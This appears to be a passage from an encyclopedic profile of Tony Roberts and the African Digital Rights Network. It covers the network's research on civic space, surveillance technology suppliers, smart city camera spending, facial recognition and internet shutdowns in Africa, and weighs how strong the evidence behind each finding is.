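The four private funders gave $1.14 million, including $1 million from Ford and Open Society. The network had 30 members by early 2021, according to APC, and Roberts now puts it at more than 75 researchers from over 30 African countries. His figure describes the network he built over five years, so it may include people no longer active.

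### The ten-country study

The network's first publication, *Digital Rights in Closing Civic Space* (Roberts, 2021), collected reports on Zimbabwe, Zambia, Uganda, Sudan, South Africa, Nigeria, Kenya, Ethiopia, Egypt and Cameroon. Civic space is the freedom people have to speak, meet, organise and protest. The editors wanted a spread of regions, income levels and political conditions, but their choice of countries also depended on money, contacts and who agreed to take part.

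Each report covered 2000 to 2020. It described the country's politics, civic space and technology, then identified cases in which people had used digital tools to open or close civic space. Because of Covid-19, the authors worked from their desks, mostly with material already online. Roberts wrote the collection's introduction with Abrar Mohamed Ali, a researcher in Khartoum who also wrote the report on Sudan. The examples were sorted over several rounds into categories drawn from the examples themselves. Roberts and Hernandez, by contrast, had chosen the five A's before they sorted their interviews.

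The total was 65 openings in ten categories and 115 closings in 12. Wider phone and internet access and social media activism opened space in all ten countries. Surveillance and restrictive laws closed it in all ten, and arrests for online speech did so in nine.

The reports often describe governments and citizens responding to each other's tactics. In Zimbabwe, activists sent political messages by bulk text, and in 2013 the government banned bulk texting. When protest moved to social media, the government made it unaffordable by raising prices 500 per cent in 2016 and 2,500 per cent in 2017. Citizens sometimes found ways around restrictions. When Sudan's government blocked social media during protests in 2018, people who knew how to use virtual private networks, which disguise a user's location, stayed online.

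Roberts wrote in *Repressive governments play whack-a-mole with Africans' digital rights* (2021) that states devise three or four countermeasures for every new activist tactic. The introduction to the study roughly matches that average, listing 13 government responses to four kinds of activism, but seven of them are to social media and only one is to political blogging. The reports mention no attempt to shut down "civic tech", such as websites for monitoring public budgets. Roberts and Mohamed Ali suggested further research into whether governments see it as a threat or find it easier to co-opt.

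They emphasised that they had found almost twice as many closings as openings. The size of that gap depends on how examples are counted, since one country could supply several in the same category. If each category counts only once per country, the study's tables give 70 closings and 54 openings. Neither total measures how free people were, because a nationwide internet shutdown counts the same as a ban on bulk texts.

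The result is more credible because the researchers were not looking for it. Roberts (2021) recalled in an article with the same title that they had expected mainly to document the creative ways citizens were opening space online. The study is good evidence that governments in all ten countries used several methods to restrict online speech and privacy, but much weaker evidence about how far repression outweighed activism. Roberts and Mohamed Ali called the findings preliminary, recommended interviews to check them, and admitted that they had paid too little attention to which social groups could use an "open" space.

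The only recommendation made in all ten reports was for more research and research partnerships. The network had been set up partly to plan a longer research programme, so its members had an interest in reaching that conclusion, but it was still reasonable after six months of desk research.

### Books and collaborators

The network's main themes became the book series Digital Africa, published by Zed Books, an imprint of Bloomsbury. Roberts is the series editor and has edited each volume with a colleague.

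| Year | Volume | Co-editor |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | *Digital Citizenship in Africa* | Tanja Bosch |
| 2024 | *Digital Disinformation in Africa* | George Karekwaivanane |
| 2025 | *Digital Surveillance in Africa* | Admire Mare |
| 2025 | *Internet Shutdowns in Africa* | Felicia Anthonio |
| 2025 | *Feminist Digital Citizenship in Africa* | Tanja Bosch |

Bosch, a media scholar at the University of Cape Town, also wrote the South African report in the 2021 study with Roberts. Karekwaivanane teaches African studies at the University of Edinburgh and co-wrote the report on Zimbabwe. Anthonio manages #KeepItOn, a campaign by more than 300 organisations against internet shutdowns, for the digital rights group Access Now, according to The Portobello Bookshop's *Felicia Anthonio*.

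Roberts co-wrote three of the eight chapters listed in the first volume, the Institute of Development Studies' *Digital Citizenship in Africa* (2023): the introduction with Bosch, a chapter on shutdowns with Anthonio, and one on Namibia's 2019 election with Mavis Elias. Marjoke Oosterom, a colleague at IDS, co-wrote a chapter on Nigeria with three others. She and Roberts later reviewed the academic literature on digital authoritarianism, in which those in power use digital technology to watch, censor, mislead or control people. Roberts's work with Becky Faith, also at IDS, was mainly on humanitarian aid and welfare payments, and included a study of who loses out when aid agencies in north-east Nigeria distribute cash and vouchers digitally.

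Two African organisations have been especially important to the research. CIPESA, based in Uganda, works on technology policy in eastern and southern Africa, and its researcher Juliet Nanfuka wrote the 2021 report on Uganda. Paradigm Initiative is a Nigerian social enterprise with offices in six countries, and its director, 'Gbenga Sesan, and Roberts co-edited a collection on digital identity.

Roberts has also written for readers new to the subject. Appropriating Technology's *Publications* lists his 2025 guide, *Understanding Digital Rights: Definitions, Conceptions, and Myths*, and an illustrated version he wrote with K. Abraham. In the 2021 study, he and Mohamed Ali noted the United Nations' declaration that people's offline rights must also be protected online. On that principle, a government that has promised to protect free expression cannot justify arresting a critic on the grounds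 that the criticism appeared on Facebook.

### Who sets the agenda

Roberts and Mohamed Ali argued that people cannot design effective countermeasures until researchers, journalists and activists can describe the problem in their own countries in detail. Their key recommendation was more research by African researchers and activists. Yet a British researcher at a British institute led the network, and most of its money came from Britain and Western foundations.

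The 2021 reports by African researchers also called for more local capacity. The Zimbabwe report called for the technical ability to monitor surveillance and propaganda within the country, and the Zambia report called for civil society groups to have the skills and equipment to track disinformation. The reports on Zambia, Sudan and Kenya recommended networks between countries of the global South. These recommendations are not opinions on Roberts's leadership. Nanfuka, whom APC quoted in its article on the study, talked about arrests, surveillance and self-censorship, and APC named the British funder without comment.

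Any verdict on the arrangement therefore has to be inferred from how the network divides its work, and Roberts's own participation cube is a convenient tool for this. African researchers seem to have had the most power when gathering and interpreting evidence about each country, but even there their control was incomplete, since they followed a common structure and Roberts co-wrote one of the ten reports. The four people thanked for reviewing drafts, including Hernandez and Faith, were all regular co-authors of Roberts.

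African members probably had less power at the start than later. Roberts wrote the proposals for the grants he led, and the founding plan already set country reports as the first product. Members may have helped shape that plan, since it lists many of them as partners, and the later online sessions gave them a say in what came next. On this evidence, African researchers produced most of the network's work but did not fully determine its direction, which is somewhat short of what Roberts recommends.

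Foreign funding has a practical defence, because governments are unlikely to fund research on how they spy on their critics. The 2021 study recorded that some of them also use regulations to cut off civil society's funds. Western funding did not confine Roberts to the failings of African states, and his African Sousveillance Project set out to trace surveillance equipment back to suppliers in the global North, according to the Institute of Development Studies' *Tony Roberts*. Dependence is a harder problem, because a network that relies on two foundations for most of its private money has to worry about what they will fund next.

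Leadership of the network may already be shifting. Roberts was principal investigator on every grant it received up to 2023, but he is a co-investigator on the South African award that runs to 2029. Sesan is named before him on the 2025 collection about digital identity, and CIPESA's Wairagala Wakabi is named before him on a 2026 report about surveillance in African cities.

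## Research on surveillance, digital identity and AI in Africa

Much of Roberts's research since 2020 has dealt with digital authoritarianism, a subject on which scholars had no agreed vocabulary. *Digital authoritarianism*, a 2024 review of the academic literature by Roberts and Oosterom, described governments and non-state actors using digital technologies to repress rights and freedoms. That description is broad enough that it would include an elected government that spies on journalists, or a private company that runs fake accounts for a ruling party.

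They found that researchers used several competing terms, including "networked authoritarianism" and "digital repression", and often left them undefined and applied them to very different actions. This makes countries hard to compare. If one researcher counts only blocked websites and another adds spyware and propaganda, the second will find more repression even where governments behave identically.

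The review covered 105 papers, according to *The New Technological Rival of Democracy*, a research paper from the KHAR Center. Most of the single-country papers were about China, followed by Russia, and Iran and Syria were the only other countries with more than one. There was little in-depth work on Eritrea, Myanmar, Belarus and other states that rank as more authoritarian than China, probably because reliable data are scarce. By this count, no African country was the sole subject of more than one paper. The African Digital Rights Network had been trying to fill this gap since 2020.

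### Laws, suppliers and history

Roberts began his research on surveillance by studying the law. In 2021 he edited *Surveillance Law in Africa*, a review of six countries. Appropriating Technology credits the review to him and four co-authors. He drew on it and the network's other early work to sort surveillance technology into five categories: internet interception, mobile phone interception, social media surveillance, biometric identification, and "safe city" systems that monitor public places.

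He then investigated who was selling these technologies to Nigeria, Ghana, Morocco, Malawi and Zambia. Many of the contracts were secret, so *Mapping the Supply of Surveillance Technologies to Africa* (Institute of Development Studies, 2023) draws on public sources: export licence portals, procurement notices, company press releases, news reports and civil society databases of contracts. The researchers aimed to identify the main sellers rather than record every sale.

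The five governments were together spending at least $1 billion a year on surveillance, according to the Institute of Development Studies' *African nations spending $1bn a year on harmful surveillance of citizens* (2023). Nigeria's known contracts came to at least $2.7 billion over about a decade, or $12 per citizen. Chinese companies dominated safe city systems, and Huawei and ZTE were taking the market in phone and internet interception from American and European firms. Germany, Italy and Israel were the major exporters of malware for hacking phones, while American and British companies led in social media surveillance. Of the five countries, only Malawi had turned down a Chinese safe city package.

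This evidence is useful to campaigners, who cannot press a government to refuse an export licence until they know which company wants one. There is less evidence of how police used the technology. The press release described three sets of arrests. Nigerian authorities held the pharmacist Solomon Akuma for three months without trial over a post that allegedly criticised the president. In Ghana, security agents tortured the journalist Emmanuel Ajarfor Abugri and a colleague and took their phones and laptops. The Malawian journalist Gregory Gondwe said police had been tracking his calls and knew exactly where he was.

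These are serious abuses, but reading a public post or seizing a phone doesn't require an expensive surveillance system. Only Gondwe's case points clearly to tracking, and the researchers knew of no technology that Malawi's police used for it.

*Digital Surveillance in Africa* (Abraham, Abrougui and colleagues, 2025), edited by Roberts and Admire Mare, covers eight countries. Each country chapter begins with the history of surveillance under colonial rule and after liberation, then turns to spyware, phone extraction, face recognition and other current tools. This history helps readers avoid blaming new technology for older motives, since a government that already used informers against its opponents wanted to watch them before it had equipment from Huawei. However, surveillance used to take so much labour that states could follow only a limited number of people, and automation has removed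 much of that limit.

### How a smart city system works

The Institute of Development Studies published the network's study, *Smart city surveillance in Africa*, on 12 March 2026. The study covers what the earlier research called safe city systems. Roberts and Wairagala Wakabi edited its reports, which researchers wrote about their own countries: Algeria, Egypt, Kenya, Mauritius, Mozambique, Nigeria, Rwanda, Senegal, Uganda, Zambia and Zimbabwe.

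A typical purchase is 2,000 to 5,000 cameras, according to ADF Magazine, which the US military's Africa Command publishes. The cameras send images and their locations to a control room. Software reads the number plates and turns each face into a numerical pattern, which it can compare with identity registers, driving licences and other official records. When it finds a probable match, an operator learns who the person may be and where the camera recorded them. A series of matches shows the person's route. The system needs the records as much as the cameras, because without them it could not identify the people it films.

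Many governments pay for this surveillance technology with Chinese loans on easy terms. Semafor's *Africa's rising spending on Chinese surveillance tech* (2026) gives the researchers' example of a $250 million loan from China Eximbank, a state bank. The African government might have to spend the loan with Chinese companies, buying cameras from Hikvision and a control centre that Huawei or ZTE would build and service.

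Ghana was not in the 2026 study, but its contracts show how such a deal works. Roberts (2023), in *Safety and regulating risks*, described a second phase, signed in 2018, for 8,400 cameras. China Eximbank provided $200 million and Barclays Bank of Ghana provided $35.5 million. The wider project also included 50 number-plate readers at checkpoints, a video network and a backup data centre.

In *AI*, an April 2026 CIVICUS interview, Wakabi said that suppliers also provide training and technical support, which leaves governments dependent on them for maintenance and upgrades. Parliaments and the public rarely learn how the systems operate or who can see the data.

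### The $2 billion

The researchers found that the 11 countries had spent at least $2 billion on facial recognition and car tracking. Inter Press Service's *Rapid Rise of Smart City Surveillance Tech Across Africa* lists Nigeria first at over $470 million, followed by Mauritius at $456 million and Kenya at $219 million. These three account for more than half the total. Mauritius, with about 1.3 million people, spent by far the most per person, at roughly $350, compared with about $2 in Nigeria.

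The total is a minimum because the researchers had no figures for two of the countries and only incomplete public accounts for the other nine. Governments also keep much of this spending secret. However, Roberts described the sum to the magazine *Jeune Afrique* as nearly $2 billion in contracts, and governments do not always spend the full amount they contract for.

Nigeria's $470 million does not contradict the $2.7 billion in the 2023 study, which covered all five categories of surveillance.

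Roberts also told *Jeune Afrique* that the market across Africa could reach $10 billion. Scaling up from 11 countries to the continent's 55 gives exactly that figure:

$2 billion × 55 ÷ 11 = $10 billion

If he calculated it this way, he assumed that the other 44 countries spend as much on average as a group that includes Nigeria, Egypt, Algeria and Kenya. Some do spend heavily (Ghana and Morocco had each spent more than $250 million by 2023), but the $10 billion figure is best treated as a rough guess.

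### Targeted and mass surveillance

Roberts accepts that governments can justify watching terrorists and "the most serious criminals" in the public interest, but he objects to installing thousands of cameras to watch everyone, including people "suspected of no crime".

Wakabi frames the objection using a test from human rights law, which requires surveillance to be legal, necessary and proportionate. Legality requires a clear public law that authorises the surveillance and sets its limits. Necessity requires a legitimate aim, such as preventing serious crime, that less intrusive methods could not achieve. Proportionality requires benefits that justify the intrusion on everyone affected. Police who get a judge's permission to follow a kidnapping suspect's car for two weeks could meet all three requirements. It is much harder to defend storing every driver's movements in case one of them is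 later suspected of kidnapping.

Most of the 11 governments would struggle with the first part. Biometric Update's *Smart City projects in 11 African countries reveal major digital authoritarianism risks* reports that almost none of the countries had dedicated laws on public cameras, facial recognition or AI. *AI-Enabled Mass Surveillance in Africa* (2026), a summary by the law firm CMS, says that none had assessed the human rights risks before starting its project.

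But facial recognition blurs Roberts's distinction. The software has to scan everybody in a crowd to find one wanted man. Whether this is targeted surveillance depends on who put the man on the watchlist and whether the system immediately deletes the faces that do not match. Those safeguards might satisfy Roberts, but perhaps not Wakabi, who objects to recording and analysing people's faces without consent as well as to keeping the images.

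The editors recommended laws that define permitted uses, limit how long suppliers can keep data and require judicial approval for some kinds of monitoring. They also wanted independent oversight and a way for people to seek redress for errors. Bulelani Jili, who studies Chinese technology in Africa at Georgetown University, warned that even new laws could be dangerous, since governments often use legislation to legitimise surveillance. The network's own ten-country study supports his warning, as it found restrictive laws closing civic space in every country.

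In March 2026 Nigeria's government was pushing a bill that would classify surveillance as a high-risk use of AI, according to ITWeb Africa's *Nigeria leads Africa in $470m AI surveillance spend*. Developers would have to submit annual impact assessments and could be fined up to 2 per cent of their revenue. That might restrain Huawei, but a fine based on revenue would not restrain a police force, which has none.

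### Cameras and crime

Governments defend these systems as a way to curb crime and counter terrorism, and Nyabiage reports this argument alongside critics' fears in *Chinese surveillance tech rolled out in Africa with ZTE, Hikvision and Huawei*. The argument is a serious one in Nigeria, where kidnapping and organised crime are persistent problems. Smart city packages can also include useful services such as traffic management, waste disposal and health care, according to CSIS's *China's Smart Cities in Africa*.

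The researchers found "no compelling evidence" that the cameras had reduced terrorism or serious crime, which does not show that the cameras had no effect. Roberts said he and his colleagues had seen no effort in any country to measure effectiveness. A proper test would compare crime before and after the cameras arrived with crime over the same period in similar districts without them. Outsiders would find this difficult, and EPIC's *The Rise of Chinese Surveillance Technology in Africa (part 5 of 6)* points out, in discussing Kenya, that nobody can prove the benefit without data from the system itself.

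The researchers found few prosecutions in court records that relied on surveillance footage, according to Tech Digest's *Nigeria leads Africa in AI surveillance spending with $470 million outlay*. This counts against any promise that cameras would lead to convictions, although they could still deter offenders or help police find a suspect without the footage reaching court. Nigeria's communications minister, Bosun Tijani, noted that bandits bounce their calls off several phone masts to hide their location. That helps explain why phone tracking produces so few arrests, but it gives little reason to install 10,000 cameras.

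Some accounts have overstated the findings. In *How AI is upgrading African dictatorship*, Bencherif wrote that crime numbers were not decreasing and that the mapping showed cameras clustered where opposition parties organise. The institute's release reported such clustering only in Mozambique. The release also exaggerated in describing Zambia and Senegal as having no terrorist threat or serious crime challenges. Wakabi's later description of their terrorism threats as relatively low is easier to defend.

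The lack of evidence still matters under the human rights test, because a government that wants to film a whole city must show that this is necessary, even if its critics have not proved the cameras useless.

### The chilling effect

Roberts says that unregulated surveillance creates a "chilling effect", in which people avoid protests or keep their opinions to themselves because they fear the consequences of being watched. The evidence comes mainly from people at risk and those who work with them. Wakabi reported that activists and journalists were less willing to attend protests and were censoring themselves. In Kenya, surveillance helped the authorities monitor activists during the 2024 and 2025 protests, and several of those activists were later abducted. Yosr Jouini, who wrote the Algerian report, argued that the possibility of being identified is enough to deter people, even where nobody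 can confirm that a camera led to an arrest.

*The New Technological Rival of Democracy* cites a similar finding from a 2023 survey of activists in Azerbaijan, three-quarters of whom said they were cautious on social media because of the government's ability to control the internet.

Surveillance therefore probably frightens some activists into changing what they do. The researchers have not measured how many protesters the cameras deter, and it is unknown how much of activists' fear comes from cameras rather than from police violence, informers or the arrest of friends. Governments have not measured how many criminals the cameras deter either. Kenya had bought one of the largest systems in the study, and its people still protested two years running.

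### China's part

*China's Digital Expansion in the Global South*, another systematic review, specifically discusses whether China is exporting authoritarianism along with the equipment. The tied loans and training give some support to the idea, as does a report from Uganda that a supplier's technicians helped security agencies intercept the opposition's communications.

Roberts's research also gives reasons for doubt. The 2025 book traces state surveillance in Africa back to colonial rule, long before Huawei arrived. The 2023 study found that American, European and Israeli companies sold other tools for the same purposes, and the case of Malawi showed that a government could refuse China's package. Chinese companies supplied all 11 countries in the 2026 study, but companies from South Korea, Russia, France, the United States and elsewhere were also suppliers.

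In *Digital Sovereignty in Postcolonial Africa*, Jili counts 16 African governments that use Huawei's surveillance technology, mostly through smart city projects intended to solve long-standing development problems. Governments with that aim can still use the technology against their opponents. The evidence best supports the limited claim that Chinese companies and banks have made mass surveillance easier to buy, while African governments decide whether to buy it and whom to watch.

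### Shutdowns and digital identity

Roberts's 2025 book with Felicia Anthonio is about internet shutdowns. A shutdown cuts off everyone, including the government's supporters, whereas surveillance yields more information when people keep using their phones.

*Biometric Digital-ID in Africa*, his collection with 'Gbenga Sesan from the same year, contains ten country case studies. A biometric identity scheme links a person's name to a physical feature such as a face or fingerprint. This can help people prove they are entitled to a service, but it can also create the register of named faces that a camera network needs to identify passers-by. Phones raise a similar problem. Malawi requires people to register their SIM cards and links the cards to the national digital ID. The 2023 researchers thought this might have helped police track Gondwe.

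### Views on AI and current work

Roberts set out his objections to facial recognition in October 2023, in the week of Britain's AI Safety Summit. The summit focused on the risks of the most advanced AI models, while Roberts focused on countries where police were already using AI. He argued that facial recognition makes many false matches, disproportionately of people with black or brown skin, and that these can lead to the arrest of innocent people. He wanted governments to ban it until they had adequate safeguards.

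Even if software wrongly matched only one face in 1,000, scanning 100,000 people a day across a city would flag 100 innocent people daily. Roberts wrote that letting a person override the system had proved effective, but he cited no evidence. A human check may catch mistakes, but it does not protect people when the police correctly identify someone they should not be looking for.

More accurate software would not solve that problem either. In the same article, Roberts reported that Huawei's facial recognition had helped the authorities target hundreds of supporters of Bobi Wine, the Ugandan opposition politician, for arrest. Better software would have found more of them. His 2026 objection that governments should not monitor people suspected of no crime is stronger than his argument about errors, because it applies however well the technology works.

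In 2020 Roberts and Kevin Hernandez mapped the use of predictive analytics in humanitarian work. In 2022 he and Zheng considered whether reliance on data was dehumanising development. His scepticism about AI for development, including efforts to make it inclusive, follows from his 2025 "anti-politics" essay. He bases it on his experience with earlier technologies rather than on findings about AI projects.

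Alongside the South African research award, Roberts returned to participatory video in 2026, publishing a chapter with Soledad Muñiz and Valentina Baú on 60 years of its history. He and Muñiz had written an earlier version covering 50 years in 2020.
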